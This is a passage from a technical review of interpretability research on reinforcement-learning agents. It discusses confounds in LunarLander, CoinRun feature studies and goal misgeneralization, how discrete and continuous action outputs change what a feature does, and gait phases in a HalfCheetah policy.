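For $k = 1$ the bound is 95%, so one success is compatible with failure almost everywhere else. For $k = 10$ it is 26%. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues saw a difference between actor and critic in all three of their tasks, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. A researcher would need 59 successes in a row to bring the bound below 5%.

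Even these bounds are generous, because they assume that someone drew the environments at random from the set of interest. Benchmarks do not come about that way. Trott notes that the language models available for study exist because of particular research or commercial interests, and small tasks are no different. Researchers favour LunarLander because agents learn it quickly and its inputs have names, and both properties make a tidy interpretability result more likely. Benchmarks also resemble one another. If the environment effects of $k$ tasks have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average of

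$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. With ten tasks from the same library and $\rho = 0.5$, that is 1.8.

### Confounds that every lander shares

Using many seeds also doesn't protect against a wrong label, because all 25 landers learn in the same environment. If two quantities always change together in that environment, both explanations will fit every seed, and even perfect agreement between seeds won't show which one is right.

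The most obvious confound is that the lander agent receives vertical speed directly as an input, so a neuron that tracks vertical speed may only be copying that input. An agent that sees through a camera has to work out its speed from images, so such a neuron may be harder to find in it. The confound can also make findings appear to transfer better than they do. Simulated robots often receive their joint angles and velocities as inputs, so finding neurons for these in a walking agent may show only that both tasks provide convenient inputs.

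The correlation between height and speed in good landings can also distort a test of transfer. Suppose it is 0.95 over the recorded flights. A neuron that follows height perfectly will then have a correlation of 0.95 with speed, and a researcher who tests only speed will probably call it a speed neuron. In a drone cruising at constant height, this neuron would hardly change as the drone's speed varied. The speed feature would seem to have failed to transfer, although the network never had one.

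The goal never moves either. The landing pad is always at the origin of the coordinates, so "right of the pad" and "right of the centre of the screen" are the same condition. The standard task therefore can't show whether the neuron that Jiang and colleagues connected with the left engine responds to the pad or to a fixed position on the screen.

Finally, the lander has one body. A craft that falls at speed $v$ and can slow down at a rate $a$ needs a height of

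$$h = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. Since the engine and gravity are fixed, so is $a$, and the network can learn where to brake as a boundary between safe and unsafe pairs of height and speed. It has no reason to represent engine power. If the craft could slow down only half as fast, the boundary would be at twice the height. A label such as "falling fast and below 0.3" may describe a neuron in this lander accurately and still be wrong for any craft with a weaker engine.

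### CoinRun and the diversity hypothesis

One remedy for such confounds is to vary the training environment, and there is some evidence from the platform game CoinRun that this changes what researchers find inside the network. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left of each level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching obstacles or enemies. A program generates every level from a seed number, so researchers can train one agent on 100 levels and another on 100,000.

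In 2020, researchers studied a CoinRun agent trained with PPO, which received the game as images and chose among nine discrete actions. In the third of its five convolutional layers, they found directions that responded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, among other things. They then edited the weights so that the next layer no longer received the buzzsaw direction. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent failed because of a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures because of enemies did not rise. Nobody has reported this kind of intervention for a lander. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edited agent must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

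The researchers found interpretable features only when the agent had trained on many levels, and then mostly in that one layer. The features represented objects, which CoinRun's level generator rearranges without changing the rules of the game. The researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network usually forms interpretable features of a given kind, such as features of objects, if and only if its training varies enough in that respect. They reasoned that a network that can memorise its levels gains little from a general buzzsaw detector. For instance, an agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have used irrelevant background objects to memorise how much time was left in each level.

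To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then rated how many of eight features were interpretable in each agent. The table shows averages over agents, and the last column also averages over the two raters.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features that raters found interpretable |
|---|---|---|
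| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so the training score did not reveal these differences. The ratings are rough. For one of the 100-level agents, one rater found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. A rise from 14% to 84% is probably too large for these flaws to explain, but the exact shape of the curve is unreliable, and the researchers regarded the hypothesis as far from proven. The link with generalisation is also weaker than their reasoning suggests. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, performance on unseen levels improved by 11 points, but the share of interpretable features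 did not.

If the hypothesis is right, the variety in a benchmark affects what an interpretability study can find there. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 study of what actors and critics represent, used the easy setting of Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes a version of CoinRun. That setting has 200 training levels, which is in the part of the table where raters found few interpretable features. Jiang and colleagues found neurons with simple labels in LunarLander, where one might expect few interpretable features because the starts vary but the goal and the craft do not. The named inputs could account for this, since the hypothesis is about features that a network has to build, and the LunarLander network receives many of its features as inputs.

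### What happened when the coin moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. Going to the coin and going right therefore earned the same reward, no matter how many levels the agents trained on. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They did so consistently across training seeds.

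A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), used the same set-up and reports the rates. An agent trained on 100,000 levels, as many as the agents in the last row of the table, collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper concludes that the agent did not seek out the coin, and attributes the small difference to its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

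The team that had moved the coin also tested the published agent from the 2020 study, and it too ignored the coin. When they repeated the feature analysis on levels with moved coins, no feature seemed to detect coins regardless of context, and the critic generally gave the coin no positive weight. This analysis is weaker evidence than the agent's behaviour. The new levels came from the Procgen version of the game, which lacks the original's squares showing the agent's velocity, so more than the coin's position had changed. The coin detector may also have responded as before while the critic gave it less weight. Measuring the original coin direction on the new levels would show whether it still detected coins.

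Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. In 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going right and passed through all 114 times it reached the wall. The 2020 study had identified its features mainly by their effect on the critic, so even a correct account of those features might not explain where the agent goes.

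A little variety in the coin's position during training changed the result. When 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, agents sought the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to seek coins anywhere. Agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze needed much more variety. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

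This work does not refute the diversity hypothesis, which concerns whether features are interpretable, not what the agent pursues. But it shows that variety in one aspect of an environment does not make up for a lack of it in another. Training on a hundred thousand layouts taught the agent to deal with obstacles anywhere but did not require it to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. For a lander, random pushes at the start will help separate position from speed, but the pad must also move to separate its location from the centre of the screen.

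### How far causal evidence reaches

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a general argument about this sort of problem in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, they point out, no method can recover the two separately from it. Several explanations then fit everything the researcher has observed, and the evidence supports only the conclusions those explanations share. Other conclusions may be true, but the evidence gives no reason to expect them to hold when conditions change.

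They sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder and illustrate it with a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. On the first rung, a researcher observes that certain activations in one layer predict refusal. This shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. On the second rung, the researcher replaces the activations and the rate of refusal changes. This shows that the intervention works under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found the mechanism of refusal or that the intervention will work against new ways of tricking the chatbot. The third rung concerns whether, for a single prompt that the chatbot answered, a particular change to its activations would have made it refuse. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

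A third-rung question about landers is whether this particular craft would still have crashed with its tilt feature removed. This is easier to investigate than similar questions about most systems, because a simulator can restart the flight from the same state with the same random numbers, so that the feature is the only difference. The researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed, such as whether other parts of the network may compensate.

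In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers and 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without implying causation. Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings.

Causal evidence helps with transfer because it can reveal what an effect depends on. Suppose that removing a spin feature raises a lander's crash rate by 50 percentage points on flights that begin with a hard spin, and by 5 points on the rest. If 20% of flights begin with a spin, the average effect is $0.2 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 5 = 14$ points. In general, with $\Delta(z)$ for the effect in situation $z$ and $P_{\text{new}}(z)$ for how common that situation is in the new setting,

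$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \sum_z P_{\text{new}}(z)\,\Delta(z)$$

For a gustier version of the task in which 60% of flights begin with a spin, the prediction is $0.6 \times 50 + 0.4 \times 5 = 32$ points. This prediction holds if only the mix of situations changes. But an agent that sets throttles, or one that shares its airspace with other agents, might rely on spin to a different degree in the same situation. Then $\Delta(z)$ changes too, and we can't predict by how much from the lander data.

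Even a successful intervention in one setting does not show that a finding will hold in others. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that browses websites and sometimes tries to use buttons or search boxes that do not exist. A linear probe could predict these errors before the model had written anything. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the errors but disrupted 7% of valid actions. A minor change in how the prompt listed the available actions removed much of the steering effect, which suggests that the direction partly captured the format of the list.

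Some researchers doubt that the causal programme is worth the trouble. They take a pragmatic view, on which one should choose test tasks that resemble the final goal and judge a method by its results on them, whether or not it has identified a unique cause. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about the goal only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test but fail on the goal, so the pragmatic approach needs the same evidence as the causal one. This reply seems right for claims about untested settings, but it has less force when researchers can test directly in the setting that matters, because they then don't need to generalise very far.

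### In defence of the single case

All of this counts against using a single environment to estimate what happens in others, but other uses need no estimate of $\tau$. For example, one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. In one game, CoinRun, moving the coin refuted the claim that any agent trained with a correct reward, on enough levels to play well, would pursue what the reward was for. Langosco and colleagues said that several descriptions of the agent's behaviour were possible, and that for their purposes it was enough that one plausible substitute goal existed.

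The web agent also provides evidence against an assumption of common interpretability methods, that a few components account for a given behaviour. Aghzal and colleagues amplified and dampened many combinations of components, and the best combination corrected only 8.9% of the errors. This shows that the assumption is unsafe to take for granted, but not how often it fails.

When a claim rests on a single case, the result in that case must be real, and repeating the experiment with many seeds helps show that it is. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), an audit of agents trained with the help of logical rules, rests one of its claims on a single FrozenLake task, in which the agent crosses a small grid of ice. The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 seeds, with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, with two learning algorithms and with altered learning settings. They accept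 that one task is not a survey of environments and that small environments are a real limitation for claims about continuous control, but the repetitions make it hard to dismiss the result as an accident. Similarly, the narrow range of $0.60 \pm 0.04$ in the lander example is good evidence that the feature matters to landers.

A positive result from one environment can show that something is possible. Finding one lander with a feature that demonstrably controls braking would prove that a small network trained on reward alone can develop such a feature, but not how common such networks are. Trott considers the objection that interpretability aims to describe individual models, in which case generalisation does not matter. This is sometimes true, as when an engineer has to certify one particular controller. Trott replies that most of the field is looking for mechanisms that recur, and would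 have a much harder job if there were none.

Most hypotheses about other agents also come from single cases, and some deserve more confidence than others. Trott suggests that a mechanism is a better candidate for generalising if its function is closely tied to what the model processes and what training rewards. For example, language models of many sizes have components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next again, which clearly helps them predict text. By this standard, a feature that compares speed with remaining height is a good candidate for generalising to any craft that has to land softly, but a feature that signals when to switch engines is a poor one, because the need to alternate comes from a rule that allows only one action per step.

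LunarLander's simplicity can be an advantage, because a method that fails with eight named inputs and a small network is unlikely to do better on a robot with cameras, unless the failure is specific to the lander's list of actions, as with the linear regression in *ReShap*. A method that works on LunarLander may still fail almost anywhere else.

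## How continuous actions change what a feature does

In a lander's actor, a feature for vertical speed can make some of the four actions more likely and others less. A similar feature in a walking robot's actor can make a motor push slightly harder. Both networks multiply the activations of the last hidden layer by a matrix of output weights, but the result determines action probabilities in the lander and motor force in the robot. The effects of the same change inside the two networks can therefore be hard to compare.

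### From the last hidden layer to the action

Suppose a researcher steers an agent by adding $\alpha d$ to the activations $h$ of the actor's last hidden layer, where $d$ is the direction of a feature and $\alpha$ is the strength. A discrete actor gives each action the score $W_a \cdot h + b_a$, where $W_a$ holds the output weights for action $a$. Steering adds $\alpha W_a \cdot d$ to that score. The softmax makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities (the log-odds) is the difference between their scores. Steering shifts it by

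$$\Delta \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \alpha\,(W_a - W_b)\cdot d$$

This shift is the same in every state, but its effect on the probabilities depends on what they were before the shift. In a choice between two actions, a shift of 1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.6%. If the agent always takes the action with the highest score, its choice changes only when the shift puts a different action first.

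The probabilities of discrete actions also must sum to 100%, so raising one lowers the others. Suppose a lander has a 50% chance of firing its main engine, a 20% chance of firing the left engine, a 10% chance of firing the right engine, and a 20% chance of doing nothing. A feature that adds 1 to the left engine's score raises that engine's probability to 40%. The main engine's probability falls to 37%, although the feature doesn't change its score. A researcher who counted only main-engine firings might conclude that the feature suppresses braking.

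A continuous actor usually outputs a normal (Gaussian) distribution for each motor, as Bian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RN-D*, describe. The network computes the mean, $\mu = W h + b$. The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets how much the agent varies its actions to explore, and it may or may not depend on the state. Steering shifts the mean by

$$\Delta\mu = \alpha\, W \cdot d$$

This shift is an amount of torque or throttle, and it is also the same in every state. Usually each motor has its own independent distribution, so a shift in one does not change the others.

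A common way to compare two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log p(a)/q(a)$ over actions drawn from $p$. It is zero when the two are identical. For two normal distributions with the same $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta\mu$, it works out to

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{(\Delta\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A shift of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.02 when $\sigma = 0.5$ and of 2 when $\sigma = 0.05$. Bian and colleagues note that $\sigma$ commonly shrinks during training as the agent explores less. The divergence could therefore grow a hundredfold even if the feature still moved the motor by the same amount.

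Motors have limits, so many actors pass their output through the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from $-1$ to 1. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (Flavin and Sen, 2026) uses actors of this kind. A feature's effect on the action then depends on the mean before the tanh. If that mean is 0.2, a shift of 0.5 moves the action from 0.20 to 0.60. If it is 2.0, the same shift moves the action only from 0.96 to 0.99. The KL divergence does not reflect this difference, because tanh is reversible and so leaves the divergence between two distributions unchanged. With a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.5$ before the tanh, the divergence is 0.5 in both cases.

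Some features may also be directly useful at the output of one kind of actor but not the other. The discrete lander has separate scores for its left and right engines, so a feature that detects imminent drift in either direction can raise both. If one signed number controls both engines, raising it favours the right engine over the left, so the network must combine the feature with information about direction before using it at the output. Such features might be common in the last layer of the discrete network and absent from that of the continuous one, even if both networks represent the drift somewhere.

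### Measuring effects on a common scale

Several natural measures of a feature's effect therefore can't be used to compare the two kinds of agent. A shift in log-odds can't be compared with a shift in a mean, because log-odds have no physical unit and the mean is an amount of torque or throttle. The share of time steps on which the action changes is useful for a discrete agent, but almost any intervention changes a continuous agent's action at almost every step. The KL divergence can be computed for both, but it also depends on $\sigma$ in the continuous agent and on the agent's confidence in the discrete one. In the two-action example, the same shift in log-odds gives a KL divergence of 0.12 when the action's probability starts at 50% and 0.004 when it starts at 99%.

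Changes in action values should be compared carefully, even between agents that both compute them. Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker (2026), in *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*, trained agents on eight simulated control tasks, with up to nine settings for each motor. At the end of training, the highest and lowest of the nine values typically differed by only 0.5% to 2.9% of their average, depending on the task. Most of an action's value comes from how well the agent will do afterwards, which one motor command barely affects. A feature that changes a value by 1% may therefore look negligible but still reverse the ranking of the settings. Such a change is better measured against the gap in value between the best and second-best actions than against the value itself.

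For two versions of the same task, a researcher can compare what happens after the action. In the discrete lander, raising the probability of the main engine from 50% to 73% raises its average power by 23 percentage points, and a researcher can also compute average power for a continuous lander. The change in vertical speed over the next ten steps would be a better measure because it includes the agent's own corrections. Distances between actions are a poor substitute. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) compared robot policies with different kinds of output and found no consistent relationship between the average error in predicted actions and success at the task.

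A lander and a walking robot have no engine in common, so even average power can't be used to compare them. One option is to test whether removing a feature does more damage than removing any of 100 random directions in the same network, which means the same thing for both agents. Each random direction should remove about as much activation as the feature does. This test shows whether a feature is unusually important to its own network, but not whether it is equally important to both.

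### Critics that take the action as an input

The form of the action can also change the critic. A DQN takes only the state as input and outputs one value per action:

$$Q(s,a) = W_a \cdot h(s) + b_a$$

The action appears only in the choice of output weights, so the hidden features describe the state alone. A throttle has too many settings for this, so SAC's critic takes the action as a further input and outputs a single number:

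$$Q(s,a) = w \cdot h(s,a) + b$$

A critic that takes both the state and the action as input can have features that describe them together, such as "full throttle while already climbing", which makes labels harder to check. In recorded flights, a competent lander opens the throttle when it falls fast, so a unit that responds to the throttle command will look like one that responds to falling speed. The researcher can tell the two apart by feeding the critic the same state with different actions and checking whether the unit's activation changes.

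Even a correctly labelled state feature plays a different role in the two networks. In a DQN, a last-layer unit for falling speed can favour the main engine by having a larger weight on that action than on the others. In a SAC critic, the actor learns from the slope of the value with respect to the action:

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a} = \sum_i w_i \frac{\partial h_i(s,a)}{\partial a}$$

A last-layer unit that responds only to the state contributes nothing to this sum. It can lower the predicted return of a falling lander, but it does so equally for every throttle setting, so it doesn't steer the actor toward any particular setting. A counterpart to the DQN's unit would have to respond to the combination of falling speed and throttle.

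Flavin and Sen also test an intermediate kind of critic, which takes the continuous part of an action as input and has a separate output for each discrete option. PPO's critic usually takes only the state as input, whether actions are discrete or continuous, so comparing two PPO agents avoids this complication.

### The continuous version of LunarLander

Gymnasium's continuous lander takes two numbers between $-1$ and 1. The first controls the main engine, which is off below 0. Above 0, its power rises from 50% to 100%. The second controls the side engines. Values below $-0.5$ fire the left engine and values above 0.5 fire the right, again at 50% to 100% power. Neither fires between those values.

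These thresholds are another reason a feature's effect depends on the starting point. The table shows how the same shift of 0.5, passed through a tanh actor, affects the main engine, ignoring exploration noise.

| Mean before tanh | Command to the engine | Engine power |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 → −0.5 | −0.76 → −0.46 | off → off |
| −0.2 → 0.3 | −0.20 → 0.29 | off → 65% |
| 0.2 → 0.7 | 0.20 → 0.60 | 60% → 80% |
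| 2.0 → 2.5 | 0.96 → 0.99 | 98% → 99% |

The continuous version of Lunar Lander is a well-controlled test of transfer. The source file *lunar_lander.py* uses the same craft, physics, observations and reward formula for both versions, with a fuel penalty proportional to engine power. A researcher can also keep the algorithm the same by training both with PPO. Jiang and colleagues reported similar structures in a continuous lander, but they compared a PPO agent with a DQN, so the algorithm changed along with the action space.

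The continuous version does change one thing besides the throttle, because the file checks the main and side engines separately and both can fire at once. The hand-written pilot at the end of the file shows why this matters. From the state it computes how much the craft needs to brake, $u$, and how much it needs to turn, $q$. The formulas for $u$ and $q$ are identical in the two versions, so their meaning is fixed, but the pilot uses them differently:

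- In the discrete version, it fires the main engine if $u$ is greater than both 0.05 and $|q|$. Otherwise it fires a side engine if $|q|$ is greater than 0.05.
- In the continuous version, it sends $20u - 1$ to the main engine and $-20q$ to the side engines, cutting off both at $-1$ and 1.

When $u = 0.06$ and $q = 0.02$, the discrete pilot fires the main engine at full power. If $q$ is 0.08 instead, it fires only the left engine. The continuous pilot runs the main engine at 60% for both values of $q$ and adds the left engine when $q = 0.08$. Removing $q$ would therefore affect braking only in the discrete version. An experiment on trained networks could easily find the same pattern, and it would be wrong to attribute it to the graded throttle.

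Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, built a version of the lander that could separate the two changes. They wanted a person and an agent to share the controls, but the standard list of actions prevented the two from acting at the same time. In their version, the main engine is on or off and the side engines are off, left or right, which gives six combinations at fixed power. Their version also runs the side engines at 70% power and penalises landings away from the pad. If these last two differences were removed, comparing it with the standard lander would isolate the effect of firing engines together, and comparing it with the continuous lander would isolate the effect of the throttle.

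This is still a weak test. Every version supplies vertical speed and tilt as inputs, so they will be readable from almost any network. The agent controls only two numbers, and a quarter of all possible commands switch off every engine. According to the documentation, an engine should run at full power or not at all, so a good continuous lander may hardly use its throttle. If a feature lost its role even here, it would be rash to expect it in a robot, but keeping its role here would be only weak evidence that it would carry over.

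A readable policy for this lander gives some idea of how much a throttle adds. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, trained decision trees that test one input at a time and end in a formula for each engine. One branch applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above $-0.07$ and the angular velocity is positive. With $\theta$ for the tilt, its formulas are

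$$\text{main} = 2.1\,\theta + 0.2, \qquad \text{side} = 9.8\,\theta - 0.5$$

In the commands that reach the engines, tilt changes the main engine's power gradually but works almost as a three-way switch for the side engines. As the tilt goes from $-0.05$ to 0.15 radians, the main engine's power rises steadily from 55% to 76%. Over the same range, the side command goes from nearly full power on the left engine to nearly full power on the right, with a range of about six degrees in between where neither fires.

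Trees that ended in constants instead of formulas averaged 192 points with 32 branches, while trees whose formulas could use all eight inputs averaged 300 with eight branches. A neural network with 68,610 parameters averaged 298. These scores don't establish that landing well requires graded thrust, because the trees with constants had a second limitation. A tree that tests one input at a time has to approximate every slanted boundary with steps, which a neural network with four discrete actions does not have to do. Graded thrust was also not enough by itself, since trees whose formulas used a single input had it and averaged only 190.

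### Policies that use extreme actions

Other simulated bodies, like the lander, have little use for intermediate settings. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) replaced the normal distribution with a choice between two settings for each motor, full power one way or the other, which engineers call bang-bang control. Agents limited to these extremes generally did as well as ordinary ones at making simulated bodies walk, run or spin an object. This was tested with four learning algorithms, including PPO and SAC. Ordinary agents also tended towards the extremes.

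The explanation comes from optimal control theory. In a simplified model, there is no randomness and a motor's effect is proportional to its command $a$, which lies between $-1$ and 1. The best command at each moment then maximises $k a - c(a)$, where $k$ is how much a push in the positive direction is currently worth and $c(a)$ is the cost of the action.

| Cost of the action | Best command |
|---|---|
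| None | $1$ if $k > 0$, $-1$ if $k < 0$ |
| $\lvert a \rvert$, like fuel | $0$ if $\lvert k \rvert < 1$, otherwise an extreme |
| $a^2$, like energy | $k/2$, up to the limits |

With no penalty on actions, a feature that influences $k$ matters only if it changes the sign of $k$, much as a feature in a discrete agent matters only if it changes which action ranks highest. With an energy penalty, every small change in $k$ changes the command until the command reaches its limit. How far a finding from discrete actions carries over may therefore depend on the reward as much as on the action space. LunarLander penalizes fuel use in proportion to engine power, so it belongs in the middle row.

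The formulas for the two kinds of actor are also closer than they look. If a motor has only the settings $-1$ and 1, and $z$ is the log-odds between them, its average command is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} - \frac{e^{-z}}{1+e^{-z}} = \tanh(z/2)$$

This is the same curve as in the tanh actor. Raising the log-odds from 0.4 to 1.4 moves the average command by 0.41, the same amount as a shift from 0.2 to 0.7 in the tanh actor. The agent with two settings produces this average by switching back and forth between them, but Seyde and colleagues suggest that a robot's body can smooth out rapid switching. If so, the two agents would move in much the same way.

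They also tested whether trained agents needed the intermediate settings, by having agents limited to the two extremes imitate ordinary ones. The imitators did surprisingly well on every task except controlling a humanoid. In another task, an ordinary agent used extreme commands to swing a pole upright and then near-zero ones to keep it there. An agent with only the extremes could also balance the pole, but it kept incurring the penalty for large commands.

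Later work found more situations in which finer control helps. In *Growing Q-Networks*, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024) penalized agents in proportion to the square of each command. At the lower of two penalty rates, a body with six motors at full power would lose 0.6 points per step. Agents that progressed from two settings per motor to nine ended up clearly better than those that stayed at two. Extreme commands also worked poorly on a robot arm when they set its velocity, because there is less inertia to smooth them. In *StaQ* (2025), extremes worked well in most environments, but seven settings per motor did better in all but one. Nooranbakht and colleagues found that a bang-bang agent beat their agent with up to nine settings at making a two-legged body run (738 points to 713) but lost to it on a simulated cheetah (648 to 788). The two agents also used different algorithms, so the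 settings may not explain either result.

Most of this evidence concerns behaviour. An agent whose commands are always extreme might compute a yes-or-no answer, or a graded quantity that the tanh then pushes to the limit. A lander fires at 98% power if its mean before the tanh is 2 and at almost exactly 100% if the mean is 6. It behaves almost identically in both cases, but a feature would have to lower the mean much more to switch the engine off from 6. Recording the means before the tanh would show which is the case, and it takes almost no extra compute.

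### Actions split into bins

A researcher can also make a continuous-control agent's output discrete by dividing each motor's range into bins and having the network choose one with a softmax. Bian and colleagues point out that the rest of PPO can stay the same, so this is a convenient way to isolate the effect of the output's form. Their own agents, which combined bins with a more heavily regularised network, learned faster and scored higher than standard Gaussian agents at simulated walking and object handling.

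Bins might still lead a network to learn different features, because they change the training signal. In a simple case where every action earns the same return $R$, the true gradient is zero, so any gradient estimated from sampled actions is noise. Bian and colleagues show that the average squared gradient in this case is $R^2/\sigma^2$ for a Gaussian's mean and at most $R^2(1 - 1/K)$ for the scores of $K$ bins. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $R = 1$, that is 100 for the Gaussian and less than 1 for the bins. The ratio means little because the gradients are for different kinds of parameters, but only the Gaussian's gradient grows without limit as exploration shrinks and $\sigma$ approaches zero.

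Bins also work for robots that learn from demonstrations. Yi and colleagues divided each action coordinate into 512 bins and compared these with continuous outputs in small policies and in vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. On one set of simulated kitchen tasks, policies that built up their actions over several steps succeeded 53.9% of the time with bins and 52.7% with continuous outputs. Policies that predicted everything in one step did worse with bins (27.1% against 38.8%), but a technique called guidance, which sharpened the predictions, raised the binned figure to 49.2%. The one-step policies had more trouble with coordination than with precision, because they chose each bin independently and could combine parts of two incompatible movements.

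Nothing in a plain softmax marks bin 200 as close to bin 201, but Yi and colleagues found that neighbouring bins end up with similar output weights. This affects the log-odds formula, because when $W_a$ and $W_b$ are nearly equal, no feature can do much to favour one bin over its neighbour. It can only favour one part of the range over another. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the weights change in proportion to a bin's position $x$, so that $W_x = c + x v$ for fixed vectors $c$ and $v$. Steering then multiplies each probability by $e^{\lambda x}$, with $\lambda = \alpha\, v \cdot d$, before the softmax rescales them to sum to one. If the probabilities follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the curve keeps its shape and its mean moves by

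$$\Delta\mu = \lambda \sigma^2$$

The binned actor then behaves like a Gaussian one, except that the same intervention moves its mean less when the distribution is narrower. With $\lambda = 1$, the mean moves by 0.25 when $\sigma = 0.5$ but by only 0.01 when $\sigma = 0.1$, whereas a Gaussian actor's mean moves equally far at any $\sigma$. A feature could therefore seem to lose its influence on a binned actor late in training only because the action distribution had narrowed.

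Agents without an actor can use bins too. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning*, adapted the DQN to bodies with up to 38 motors. Three settings for each of 38 motors give more than $10^{18}$ combinations, too many to list, so the network outputs a value for each setting of each motor and averages them:

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} Q_j(s, a_j)$$

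This takes 114 outputs instead. The agents were competitive with leading continuous methods, though Nooranbakht and colleagues got very low scores from the same design in their own untuned runs and did not investigate why. The design is attractive for interpretability because each output is again a linear function of features that describe only the state. DuPlessie's calculation of how a feature affects the action values in Ms. Pacman would work unchanged on a simulated walker, applied to each motor separately.

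Splitting the value by motor can still give a feature a new role. In a small illustrative game from Seyde and colleagues, two motors push a mass, each along its own axis. The reward is highest when both push in the positive direction or both in the negative, and opposite pushes bring a penalty. When the game lasted one step and the penalty was high, the agent could not solve it consistently, because neither motor's values depended on what the other was doing. When the game lasted longer, the agent succeeded by using the mass's velocity, which both motors' values depend on, to choose matching directions. A standard DQN wouldn't need velocity for this coordination, because it gives each pair of pushes its own value.

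## What has been found inside continuous-control agents and robots

The continuous lander closely resembles the discrete one. Researchers have also studied agents that differ from it much more, including a simulated cheetah with six motors, a single network trained on 11 kinds of simulated body, and robot arms that follow written instructions. Three kinds of result in this work are easy to confuse. First, an interpretability method can work on an agent with continuous actions, meaning that it yields features or descriptions that pass some test. Second, the features can be similar in kind to those in small discrete agents, such as features for contact or for the next action. Third, a single feature can keep its meaning on a task that researchers did not use to label it.

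There is good evidence that the methods work and that similar kinds of features appear. Few studies test whether a feature keeps its meaning. The strongest positive result comes from a robot policy that chooses from a list of commands, much like the discrete lander.

### Phases in a simulated gait

In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) studied an agent that controls HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional simulated cheetah, as it runs. At each step the agent receives 17 numbers, including the torso's height and pitch and the angles and velocities of the joints. It outputs six torques, which move the thigh, shin and foot of one front and one back leg. They trained the agent with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, and recorded five runs of 1,000 steps.

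To find phases in the gait, they placed the 5,000 states on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar states close together, then grouped nearby points into clusters. They tried every number of clusters from 2 to 20 and kept the one that made the next cluster easiest to predict from the present one. The measure is the conditional entropy

$$H_c = -\sum_i p(i) \sum_j p(j \mid i) \log p(j \mid i)$$

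where $p(i)$ is the share of states in cluster $i$ and $p(j \mid i)$ is how often the next state falls in cluster $j$. It is zero if each cluster always leads to the same next one. The lowest value came with ten clusters, which turned out to follow the stride. From phase 5, the take-off, the cheetah went straight back to phase 0 in 276 of 546 cases. In 244 cases it leaned further back in the air and went through phases 6 to 9, a second landing and jump, before returning to phase 0.

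These phases are very short. Only five of the 622 states in phase 1 were followed by another phase 1 state, so the phase nearly always lasts a single control step. The short loop through phases 0 to 5 takes about six steps.

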